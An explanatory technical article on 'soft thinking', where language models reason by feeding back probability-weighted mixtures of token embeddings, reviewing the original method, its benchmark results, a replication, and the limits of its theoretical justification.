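# Soft thinking: reasoning with probability-weighted mixtures of token embeddings

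## Token-by-token reasoning and what soft thinking changes

Soft thinking is a family of methods that change how a large language model reasons before it answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On hard questions, it usually writes out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought. In ordinary, discrete chain of thought, the model produces one token at each step and takes that token as its next input. In soft thinking, the next input is instead a weighted average of many tokens' numerical representations, with more weight on likelier tokens. The model still writes its final answer as ordinary text.

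Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) proposed the method that gave the family its name in *Soft Thinking*. They argued that it lets a model explore several reasoning paths at once in a single run, and it works on existing models without further training. Researchers have since studied two questions. The first is whether a mixture really carries several hypotheses through the network. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) uses the word superposition for a state in which a model's internal representation encodes several candidate continuations together. The opposite is collapse, in which the minor components vanish and the model proceeds as if it had received one token. The second question is what randomness changes, since a plain mixture removes the random draw that ordinary generation relies on.

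### One decoding step

A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each token $k$ has an embedding $e(k)$, a list of $d$ numbers that training has adjusted, with $d$ usually in the thousands. A decoding step begins by looking up the embeddings of all the tokens so far. These vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, each of which moves information between positions in the text and then transforms every position separately. At the last position the stack ends in a vector $h$, the final hidden state. An output matrix $W$, also called the unembedding matrix, turns $h$ into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

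$$z = Wh, \qquad p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

A decoding rule then picks one token from $p$, the embedding of that token joins the end of the input, and the cycle repeats.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to $p$. Suppose three tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding takes A every time, while sampling takes A in about six runs out of ten, B in three and C in one.

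Most systems adjust the distribution before sampling from it. Temperature divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.6$, the example becomes roughly 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04; at $T = 2$, it flattens to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-k filtering keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p filtering (nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $T = 1$, setting either $k = 2$ or $p = 0.8$ removes C and leaves A and B with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0.6 with top-k 30 and top-p 0.95, which are typical settings for reasoning models.

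Entropy condenses the spread of a distribution into one number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The distribution 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens, so the model's prediction at that step is quite uncertain.

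### What the choice of one token discards

If the model samples A, the next input is $e(A)$, the same vector as if A's probability had been 0.99. The vector doesn't show that B was half as likely as A, or that C was possible. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that the model commits to a single path and may abandon better ones. Running the problem again can reach B, but only if B happens to be sampled, and each new run takes as much computation as the first.

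"Discards" slightly overstates the loss, because implementations keep a key-value cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a working memory. It stores intermediate results from every earlier position so that later steps need not recompute them. They include results from much of the computation that led to the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and later positions can draw on them. But B is lost as an input, since no later computation runs on a text in which B came next. A soft token is an attempt to put B back into the input, at reduced weight, without starting a second run.

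### Weighted averages of embeddings

If three tokens A, B and C have two-dimensional embeddings at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), their average with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is (3, 1), which lies inside the triangle they form and closest to A. Non-negative weights that sum to one are called mixture weights, and the token with the largest weight is the top token. The convex hull of the three points is the set of all points that mixture weights can produce from them, which here is the triangle and its interior. For two tokens the hull is a line segment, and for a whole vocabulary it is a many-cornered solid in $d$ dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues call the continuous concept space. Discrete chain of thought feeds in only the token points, while soft thinking can use any point in the hull.

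Decoding settings move the point. Temperature 0.6 shifts it to about (2.3, 0.4), closer to A. Top-k filtering with $k = 2$ puts it at (3.3, 0), on the edge between A and B, because training-free methods rescale the surviving probabilities before averaging. *CoTS* (2026) writes the rule as

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)}, \qquad s = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\,e(v),$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens that survive the filter and $s$ is the resulting input.

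The triangle is simpler than a real vocabulary because each point inside it has only one possible set of weights. If we add a fourth token D at (10, 10), a mixture of 0.7 of A, 0.2 of B and 0.1 of D also gives (3, 1). *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) states that to rule out such overlaps, the points must be affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. A vocabulary with far more tokens than coordinates cannot meet this condition. The network receives only the vector, not the weights, so a mixture can work as several hypotheses only if the layers can recover from the vector which tokens went into it and in what proportion.

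Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, also uses the triangle to test whether a model preserves mixtures. Backour places words for a red thing, a green thing and a blue thing at the corners, then feeds the model mixtures from all over the interior. Each point is coloured by the model's answer to a question about colour. If the model preserved mixtures, the colours would form a smooth gradient.

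### Three kinds of feedback

Methods differ in what they send back to the input after each step.

| Feedback | Next input | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | $e(k)$, with $k$ drawn from $p$ | Yes |
| Mixture of embeddings | $\sum_k w_k\,e(k)$ | Only if noise enters the weights |
| Hidden state | $h$ itself | No |

Zhang and colleagues call the input a concept token when the mixture weights are the model's own probabilities, with no noise added. Soft token is the broader term for any weighted average of token embeddings, with or without noise.

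Hidden-state feedback is an older idea than soft thinking. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it under the name Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. During reasoning, Coconut skips the vocabulary and uses the final hidden state, unchanged, as the next input. They trained the model in stages, starting with written chains of thought and replacing more of the written steps with hidden states at each stage.

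That training addresses an incompatibility between hidden states and input embeddings. A pretrained network has received only token embeddings as input. Its final hidden state is trained to give good logits when multiplied by $W$, and nothing in that process requires it to resemble an embedding. Zhang and colleagues add that models below about 7 billion parameters typically use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, which helps to align the two spaces, whereas larger models usually have separate matrices. When Zhang's team fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without any training, it solved no problems on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) or LiveCodeBench (programming), and every attempt ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues also found that their models could not use hidden states as input without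 retraining.

A mixture avoids the mismatch because it is built from ordinary token embeddings, which the first layer has processed throughout training. The model converts the hidden state into probabilities and uses them to weight those embeddings. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as projecting the hidden state back into the embedding space.

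However, lying inside the convex hull cannot be the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tried an unweighted average of the five most probable tokens, which lies in the hull too. With it, QwQ-32B solved 6.66% of AIME 2024, or two problems in thirty, compared with at least 73.33% with probability weights. Closeness to a single token seems to matter. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the mixture weights that QwQ-32B produces on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as a two-token split of about 0.955 to 0.045. Most concept tokens are therefore near-copies of one ordinary token, and a model might be able to process them for that reason alone, whether or not it uses the other tokens in the mixture.

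Mixtures that spread their weight over several tokens differ more from the single-token embeddings the model was trained on. Averaging also shortens vectors. If the embeddings of A, B and C were equally long and at right angles, the 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 mixture would have only 68% of a token's length. Yue and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the length of the weight vector, which restores the scale but moves the point outside the convex hull of the token embeddings. *CoTS* warns that soft inputs, fed repeatedly to a model whose weights stay fixed, can drift away from the inputs it knows and lead to unstable or repetitive text. Even if a model can process mixtures without further training, its accuracy may drop. When Zhuang and colleagues used direct probability-weighted mixing as a baseline, QwQ-32B's average over four benchmarks fell from 72.86% with sampled tokens to 60.96%.

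Raw hidden states can work in some settings. Zou and colleagues had several copies of a pretrained model work on a problem in turn, each taking up to 80 hidden-state steps, with only the last copy writing text. Before feeding a hidden state back, they multiplied it by a matrix, computed once from the model's own input and output embeddings, to map it approximately into the input space. This raised accuracy by only 2.3% to 5.3% over unmapped states, so the model could still compute with unmapped states. Zhang and colleagues probably got a score of zero because they used hidden states for an entire chain of thought, which is much harder for the model than short stretches followed by written text. Even with the mapping, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 steps and then levelled off or declined. *LaTER* (2026) began with a similar computed mapping and found that pretrained models could use it,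 but went on to train a replacement. Hidden states therefore need training to work over long chains, while mixtures do not.

### Tools for comparing distributions and attempts

Testing whether a mixture survives inside a network means comparing what the model does with a soft token and what it does with an ordinary one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

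$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \ln \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree everywhere, but its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. From a distribution that puts all its probability on A to the 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 example, it is 0.51 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the all-A distribution gives B and C zero probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It is symmetric, never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), and is 0.16 nats for this pair.

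These measures apply to a model's final output, but researchers also want to see at which layer a mixture disappears. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output matrix and softmax to an intermediate layer's hidden state as though it were the final one. This gives a provisional next-token distribution for that layer. The method is approximate because training fits the output matrix only to the last layer.

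For whole solutions the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it by making $n$ attempts at a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. The gain depends on the attempts being different. Greedy decoding produces the same text every time, so its pass@k equals its pass@1 for every $k$. Reasoning with noise-free concept tokens has much the same limitation because the reasoning phase contains no random draw, and repeated attempts can differ only in how the model words its final answer.

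## How Soft Thinking works and what accuracy it delivers

Soft Thinking does not change the model's weights or layers. Zhang and colleagues implemented it by modifying SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, so that each reasoning step passes on a short list of tokens with their probabilities instead of a single token. The model still reads the question and writes the answer as usual.

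### From a distribution to an input vector

One step of the reasoning phase goes like this:

1. The model computes its logits, and a softmax at temperature 0.6 turns them into probabilities.
2. Top-k filtering at 30 and top-p filtering at 0.95 remove the unlikely tokens.
3. The sampler keeps at most the $n$ most probable tokens that remain. Zhang's team tried values of $n$ from 5 to 30.
4. The sampler divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
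5. The embedding layer multiplies each surviving token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results.
6. The sum becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats.

The reasoning phase ends when the most probable token is the end-of-thinking marker, a special token that reasoning models produce just before they answer. From then on the model samples ordinary tokens. The program also records the most probable token of every mixture, which gives a readable transcript.

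In the earlier example, the tokens A, B and C, with embeddings at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), averaged to (3, 1) at their unadjusted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The settings above change the result. At temperature 0.6, A and B together reach 0.96, which is past the top-p limit of 0.95, so the filter removes C. Rescaling gives A a weight of 0.76 and B a weight of 0.24, and the input becomes

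$$0.76\,(0,0) + 0.24\,(10,0) = (2.4,\,0).$$

C contributes nothing, even though it had a 10% chance of being the next token. The standard settings therefore discard some candidate tokens before the network has processed any of them.

Soft Thinking adds very little computation per step. Averaging 15 embeddings of about 5,000 numbers each takes some 75,000 multiplications, while passing one token through a model with 32 billion parameters takes roughly 32 billion. Even mixing a whole vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would add only about 2%, so the filters are useful mainly because they keep out the noise of thousands of improbable tokens. Since a soft step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, needing fewer steps reduces total computation almost proportionally.

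Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the problem 43 × 34. Ordinary chain of thought took 157 tokens to reach 1,462, and Soft Thinking took 96. The mixtures were spread over several tokens where the model was choosing how to phrase or approach the problem, but almost all the weight was on one token during the arithmetic. At steps 36 and 37, the model gave multiplying by 4 first a higher probability than multiplying by 30 first, and at step 42 it multiplied by 4. The paper presents this as path exploration spread over several concept tokens. However, greedy decoding would also have picked 4 from the same probabilities, so the example is equally consistent with a model that follows its most probable token.

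### Cold Stop

These models were not trained on mixtures, and Zhang and colleagues report that over a long run of them the model may start to repeat itself until it reaches the length limit of 32,768 tokens. Their remedy, Cold Stop, counts consecutive steps at which the entropy of the distribution is below a threshold $\tau$. When the count reaches $k$, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

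With $k = 3$ and $\tau = 0.01$, for example, the entropies 0.55, 0.004, 0.006, 0.30, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003 would trigger a stop at the seventh step. The fourth step's high entropy resets the counter, so the two low-entropy steps before it don't count. Zhang's team tried $\tau$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and $k$ values of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. A two-token mixture has an entropy of 0.01 nats when its top token holds about 99.9% of the weight, and 0.2 nats when that token holds about 95%.

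Cold Stop probably works mostly as a detector of repetition loops, although the paper describes it as a way to finish once the model is confident. The rule requires a run of 256 confident steps. If one step in twenty were uncertain, and uncertain steps fell at random, the chance that any given stretch of 256 steps contained none would be about two in a million, so healthy reasoning will rarely trigger the rule. A model that is copying its own earlier text, however, assigns high probability to nearly every token. Stopping the loop can raise accuracy because the model may already have found the answer but would otherwise never output it.

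The cause of the loops is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the unfamiliar inputs. But the reasoning phase also involves no random sampling, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, tends to produce repetitive text even when every input is an ordinary token. Running greedy decoding with Cold Stop and measuring how much of the improvement it gets would separate these causes, but the published experiments do not include that run.

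### What each component contributes

In the ablation, Zhang's team removed or replaced parts of the method and tested QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and on 279 LiveCodeBench programming problems released between August 2024 and January 2025.

| Input during reasoning | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Mean length, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, untrained | 0.00% | 0.00% | 32,768 |
| Unweighted average of top five | 6.66% | 7.49% | 30,802 |
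| Soft Thinking without Cold Stop | 73.33% | 56.98% | 12,991 |
| Soft Thinking with Cold Stop | 83.33% | 62.72% | 11,445 |

With Cold Stop, probability-weighted mixing scores 10 points higher on AIME 2024, or three problems out of thirty, and solves 16 more problems on LiveCodeBench. Response lengths fit the idea that Cold Stop interrupts loops. Failed AIME attempts averaged about 22,700 tokens without it and about 15,500 with it, calculated from the mean lengths Zhang and colleagues report for all attempts and for correct ones.

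The ablation table omits ordinary decoding, but the paper reports those results elsewhere. Sampling scored 76.88% on AIME 2024 and 62.00% on LiveCodeBench, beating Soft Thinking without Cold Stop on both. Greedy decoding scored 80.00% on AIME 2024 and 57.35% on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 160 problems and Soft Thinking without Cold Stop solved 159. For this model and these two benchmarks, Soft Thinking's whole advantage over sampling therefore depends on Cold Stop. The baselines did not use Cold Stop. The commands that Zhang and colleagues publish for reproducing their results set the baseline's entropy threshold to zero, which disables the rule.

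### The reported gains

The main experiments tested QwQ-32B and two models that DeepSeek made by training the open models Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the output of its reasoning model R1. Zhang and colleagues include MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K (1,319 school-level word problems) and GPQA-Diamond in their mathematics average, although GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. Their coding average combines LiveCodeBench with two sets of easier Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP.

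| Model | Benchmarks | Sampling | Greedy | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Mathematics | 83.84 | 84.68 | 86.32 |
| QwQ-32B | Coding | 85.70 | 83.19 | 86.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Mathematics | 81.32 | 77.68 | 83.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Coding | 83.23 | 72.70 | 84.13 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Mathematics | 81.31 | 81.92 | 82.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Coding | 83.14 | 77.30 | 83.84 |

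Soft Thinking has the highest average in every row. The largest gain over sampling is 2.48 points, for QwQ-32B in mathematics, and the gains in coding are all below one point. Zhang and colleagues also report solutions up to 22.4% shorter (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in mathematics, from 4,995 tokens to 3,875). They attribute both results to the richer content of concept tokens. If each step carries several possible continuations, as their argument about summing over reasoning paths implies, the model needs fewer steps and commits to fewer mistakes.

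The 2.48-point average gain is less impressive on closer inspection because about two thirds of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The four benchmarks count equally, so AIME has as much weight as GSM8K, which has 1,319. QwQ-32B gained 6.45 points on AIME 2024, 3.00 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.34 on MATH500 and 0.14 on GSM8K. Soft Thinking solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems. If it had solved 23, its mathematics average would have been 84.66, just under the 84.68 of greedy decoding.

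### How the comparison favours Soft Thinking

The sampling score is an average over 16 attempts at each problem, all at one fixed setting. The published commands for Soft Thinking run a single attempt. The authors chose $n$ separately for each model (15 for QwQ-32B and 10 for the DeepSeek models), then reported the best of the 16 combinations of $\tau$ and $k$. They describe no separate set of problems for making these choices. The instructions released with the code also advise users to adjust four settings for the best result on each benchmark.

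Picking the best of several runs inflates a score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose QwQ-32B always solved 18 of the 30 AIME problems, never solved 2, and had an even chance on the other 10. Its expected score would be 23 problems, or 76.67%, nearly the same as the sampling average. The best of five such runs would average 24.8 problems, or almost 83%, close to the 83.33% reported for Soft Thinking. The split between sure and uncertain problems is invented, and the real selection effect was probably milder. For instance, changing $\tau$ or $k$ has no effect on a chain of thought until Cold Stop ends it, so the 16 combinations are far from 16 independent runs. Still, the calculation shows that selection alone could produce a two-problem lead on AIME, without any benefit from concept tokens.

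Comparing a single run of Soft Thinking with an average can mislead, because results can vary between runs. The reasoning phase is deterministic in principle, but the answer phase samples at temperature 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also warn that they found some results hard to reproduce on different devices, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once. A rounding error slightly changes a mixture weight, and the altered mixture goes back into the model. After thousands of steps, this may change which token ranks first when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The paper gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

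The claim about length also has a problem, because the reported averages cover only correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues note above their tables. Hard problems take longer, so a method can lower its average by failing on more of them. On LiveCodeBench with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, correct solutions averaged 4,702 tokens with greedy decoding and 8,376 with sampling, but greedy decoding solved only 43.36% of the problems, compared with 57.33% for sampling. By this measure, greedy decoding saved more tokens in coding than Soft Thinking did on all three models.

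Soft Thinking did not lose accuracy in these experiments, so its token savings can't come from failing on hard problems in the same way. The larger savings, in mathematics with the two DeepSeek models, may well be real, but the evidence for their size is weak. About 60% of the headline 22.4% comes from AIME 2024, where the average length is based on 23 correct solutions for Soft Thinking and roughly 350 for sampling. The paper's ablation gives Soft Thinking's lengths over all attempts, including the failures that a user would also have to pay for, but the paper gives no such lengths for sampling.

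### The replication by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Baidu retested the method in *LLMs are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, using the SGLang code that Zhang's group had released. They call the noise-free version "vanilla" Soft Thinking. They ran it on QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and a third model of the same size, Skywork-OR1-32B, with the same temperature, filters and length limit as the original tests. Their eight benchmarks leave out GSM8K and add AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 easier competition problems. They averaged 32 runs on each of the three small competition sets.

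| Model | Sampling | Greedy | Plain Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 71.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 |

Plain Soft Thinking scores lower on average than sampling on every model, by 7.0, 2.3 and 3.8 points. Across the 24 individual comparisons, it scores lower in 21, the same in one and higher in two. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), gave Soft Thinking's average on the first model as 72.13 instead of 71.50. The eight underlying scores are identical in both versions and average 71.50, so the change corrects an arithmetic error. With the corrected figure, Soft Thinking is slightly below greedy decoding on that model instead of slightly above it.

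Across the three models, Soft Thinking scores on average 4.4 points below sampling but only 0.1 below greedy decoding, although its difference from greedy decoding ranges from 2.6 points worse to 2.4 points better on individual models. The similarity to greedy decoding is clearest in programming. On HumanEval, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 97.25% with sampling, 87.20% with greedy decoding and 86.41% with Soft Thinking, and Skywork-OR1-32B scores 96.95%, 81.71% and 85.37% respectively. In all nine coding comparisons, Soft Thinking is below sampling and within 4.3 points of greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the top token in the mixture, which almost entirely determined the next prediction when they took measurements inside the network. They also found that adding random noise to the mixture weights raised the average scores above those of sampling.

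The averages over 32 runs also confirm that repeated attempts with Soft Thinking give different answers. AIME 2025 has thirty problems, so a method that gave the same answers every time would score a multiple of 3.33%. QwQ-32B averaged 62.29%, which is not a multiple of 3.33%.

### Did the two teams test the same method?

Zhang's team reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 59.50% of LiveCodeBench with Soft Thinking, while Wu's team reports 44.80%. This gap is far larger than chance could explain. If both teams used the same 279 problems, as the percentages suggest, it amounts to 41 problems. With greedy decoding, the model scores 43.36% in one paper and 42.65% in the other, a difference of only two problems, so hardware and grading can't be the main reason for the gap. The two teams must have configured Soft Thinking differently.

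Cold Stop is the most likely candidate. Wu and colleagues don't mention it in either version of their paper, and they describe the reasoning as ending only when the end-of-thinking marker is the top token. Cold Stop is a setting in the code they used, so they could have left it on without saying so, but the scores for QwQ-32B suggest it was off.

| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
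| Zhang and colleagues, with Cold Stop | 83.33% | 62.72% |
| Zhang and colleagues, without Cold Stop | 73.33% | 56.98% |
| Wu and colleagues | 76.67% | 57.71% |

On both benchmarks the replication is closer to the run without Cold Stop, and on LiveCodeBench it is only two problems away. Read this way, the two papers hardly contradict each other about QwQ-32B. Mixtures alone do about as well as greedy decoding, and the original result came from combining mixtures with a rule that ends loops, at settings chosen for their scores. This explanation is less certain for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, because no one has published a comparison of runs with and without Cold Stop. Cold Stop would have to add almost 15 points on LiveCodeBench, more than twice its effect on QwQ-32B. That is conceivable because this model loses so much accuracy under greedy decoding. The choice of $n$ and of the best-scoring settings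 may account for part of the difference.

The replication also has a weakness in its baselines, some of which Wu and colleagues probably copied from the first paper without saying so. Four of their sampling scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places: 72.08 on AIME 2024, 94.50 on MATH500, 97.25 on HumanEval and 95.13 on MBPP. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so exactly. The MATH500 score also cannot come from a single run, because 94.50% of 500 questions would be 472.5 correct answers.

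The two papers' greedy scores for the same model are close but not identical, so Wu's team evidently ran greedy decoding itself. Most of the sampling scores for QwQ-32B also differ, and Zhang's team never tested Skywork-OR1-32B, so Soft Thinking's deficits against sampling on those two models, 2.3 and 3.8 points, rest on Wu's own measurements. The 7-point deficit on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B probably comes from comparing one team's sampling score with the other's Soft Thinking score.

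In the 2025 version of their replication, Wu and colleagues wrote that plain Soft Thinking improved neither accuracy nor efficiency. In the 2026 version, they said this only about accuracy, which leaves the Soft Thinking paper's claim of shorter solutions without a direct test.

### Later revisions and other results

Soft Thinking appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, some months after Wu's team first released its findings. The abstract of the conference version, by Zhang and colleagues, repeats the gain of up to 2.48 points and the saving of up to 22.4%.

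Zhang and colleagues have changed the code more than the abstract. They added two options for random noise in the mixture weights, credited them to Wu's paper, and did not dispute the replication there. In their instructions, they also caution that Soft Thinking gives "suboptimal results" on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and perhaps up to 14 billion. They suspect the cause is small models' shorter vectors, but do not test this. In their explanation, a hidden state with fewer dimensions is more likely to lie near the embeddings of unrelated tokens, which then receive some probability and distort the average.

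Model size can't be the only difficulty, since all the models in Wu's replication had 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, which is the same size, scored almost 12 points lower with direct mixing than with sampling when Zhuang and colleagues tested it on a different set of benchmarks. Training doesn't obviously put soft tokens ahead either. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt et al., 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason with soft tokens and got the best results when those models went back to ordinary tokens at inference.

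## The argument that one mixture stands for many reasoning paths

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect better answers from mixtures. A language model can reach the same answer through an enormous number of chains of thought, and its overall probability of giving that answer is a sum over all of them. They argue that a single run with concept tokens approximates this sum. Their short derivation depends on premises that the paper mostly leaves unstated.

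### From a sum over chains to a single run

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ a possible answer and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ the tokens of a chain of thought with $m$ steps. The model draws $t_1$ with probability $p(t_1 \mid x)$, then $t_2$ with a probability that depends on $t_1$, and so on. After the last step it gives the answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_m)$. Adding up all possible chains gives

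$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r)\, p(y \mid x, r), \qquad P(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $r$ is a whole chain $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and its probability $P(r)$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives 22.5 billion possible two-step chains, so nobody can compute the sum directly over chains of thousands of steps.

Zhang's team first splits off the sum over the first token. They write each token $k$ as a one-hot vector $v_k$, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The probability-weighted average of these vectors is simply the list of probabilities, which is the first concept token, $c_1$. Write $f(t)$ for $p(y \mid x, t)$, the probability of the answer when the first input is $t$. The replacement on which everything else depends is then

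$$\sum_{k} c_1(k)\, f(v_k) \;\approx\; f(c_1),$$

where $c_1(k)$ is the probability of token $k$.

On the left, the model continues separately from every possible first token, and we average the results. On the right, we average the tokens first and the model continues once.

The justification is a linear approximation. Near the mean $c_1$, a smooth function is roughly

$$f(t) \approx f(c_1) + g \cdot (t - c_1),$$

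where $g$ is the gradient, the slope of $f$ in each direction. When we average over the possible first tokens, the term with $g$ vanishes, because deviations from a mean average to zero. Only $f(c_1)$ remains.

The same replacement then applies to the second token. With $c_1$ as input, the model produces a new distribution, which becomes $c_2$, and after $m$ repetitions the result is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx p(y \mid x, c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m).$$

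### Averaging inputs instead of outputs

The replacement is exact at every set of mixture weights only if $f$ is affine, which means that a mixture of inputs always gives the same mixture of outputs. Even a very small network can violate this condition. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with token A at −1 and token B at +1, and the network turns its input $u$ into log-odds of $4|u| - 2$ for the right answer. (Log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so zero means an even chance.) Both tokens give log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of the right answer. If the model is equally likely to choose A or B, the sum over paths is also 88%. But at the midpoint, $u = 0$, the log-odds are −2 and the chance is only 12%. The error can also go in the other direction. If the sign of the log-odds is reversed, both tokens usually lead to a wrong answer and their midpoint usually leads to the right one.

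The approximation improves as one token's weight approaches 1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the example gives 87% instead of 88%, because the mean is almost the same as the top token's embedding and the other token hardly affects the sum. The derivation is therefore least reliable when several tokens share the weight, which is when keeping paths open would be most useful.

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in the appendix to *SofT-GRPO*, a paper on reinforcement learning with soft tokens. They restate the derivation and first call it a rigorous approximation of the full sum. A page later they add that it fails for "particularly smooth or spread-out distributions", where soft tokens can express only a limited amount. They suspect this is connected to their own experiments, in which training broke down when they allowed mixtures to include more tokens or spread their weight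 more evenly.

Even if a network were linear all the way to its logits, the final softmax would introduce an error. Suppose two tokens lead to log-odds of 4 and −2, or probabilities of 98% and 12%. The average of those probabilities is 55%, but an equal mixture of the tokens would give log-odds of 1, or 73%. How far real models depart from linearity has to be measured. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studied corrupted inputs rather than soft tokens, found that logits changed almost linearly for small steps away from a clean representation and less so for larger ones.

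### Choices that belong together

Zhang and colleagues' example of 43 × 34 also shows that a series of mixtures leaves out which choices go together. Suppose a model multiplies by 4 first in 60% of its chains and by 30 first in the other 40%, and always uses the remaining factor second. The mixture for the first factor has weights of 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "30", and the mixture for the second has 0.4 on "4" and 0.6 on "30". Each mixture has the right odds for its own position, but neither shows that the model always uses 30 after 4 and 4 after 30.

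| First factor | Second factor | Share of actual chains | Share implied by the two mixtures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 60% | 36% |
| 30 | 4 | 40% | 16% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 24% |
| 30 | 30 | 0% | 24% |

The last column multiplies the weights, as if the two choices were independent. In 48% of its chains, a model that chose independently would use the same factor twice and get 344 or 2,580 instead of 1,462. Its mixtures would be identical to those of the model that never repeats a factor.

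This problem remains even if the network averages each input perfectly. Suppose the final step, from the two factors to the answer, is exactly affine in each factor. Feeding in both mixtures is then the same as averaging the four rows with the weights in the last column. The right answer gets only 52%, although every actual chain reaches it, because the first token affects both the odds of the second choice and the consequences of that choice. The true sum averages the products of these two quantities, while a run with mixtures multiplies their averages. The derivation would be exact only if the whole remaining process, including later choices, were affine in the first token.

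However, later positions read the key-value cache as well as the mixtures, and the cache's vectors contain thousands of numbers. A hidden state could in principle store "30, if the first factor was 4" separately from "4, if the first factor was 30". In this problem the model could also recover the link from the question, since 34 is one 30 plus one 4. So the example doesn't prove that a model must confuse the branches, but it does show that something other than the mixtures has to keep them separate. The derivation doesn't provide such a mechanism, and there is little reason to expect one from ordinary training, because ordinary text has only one token at each earlier position.

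*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that token-level mixtures need not preserve the variety of complete reasoning chains that sampling chains separately can explore. It bases this on Wu and colleagues' finding that the top token dominates the next prediction. The point about linked choices is an additional reason for the same conclusion.

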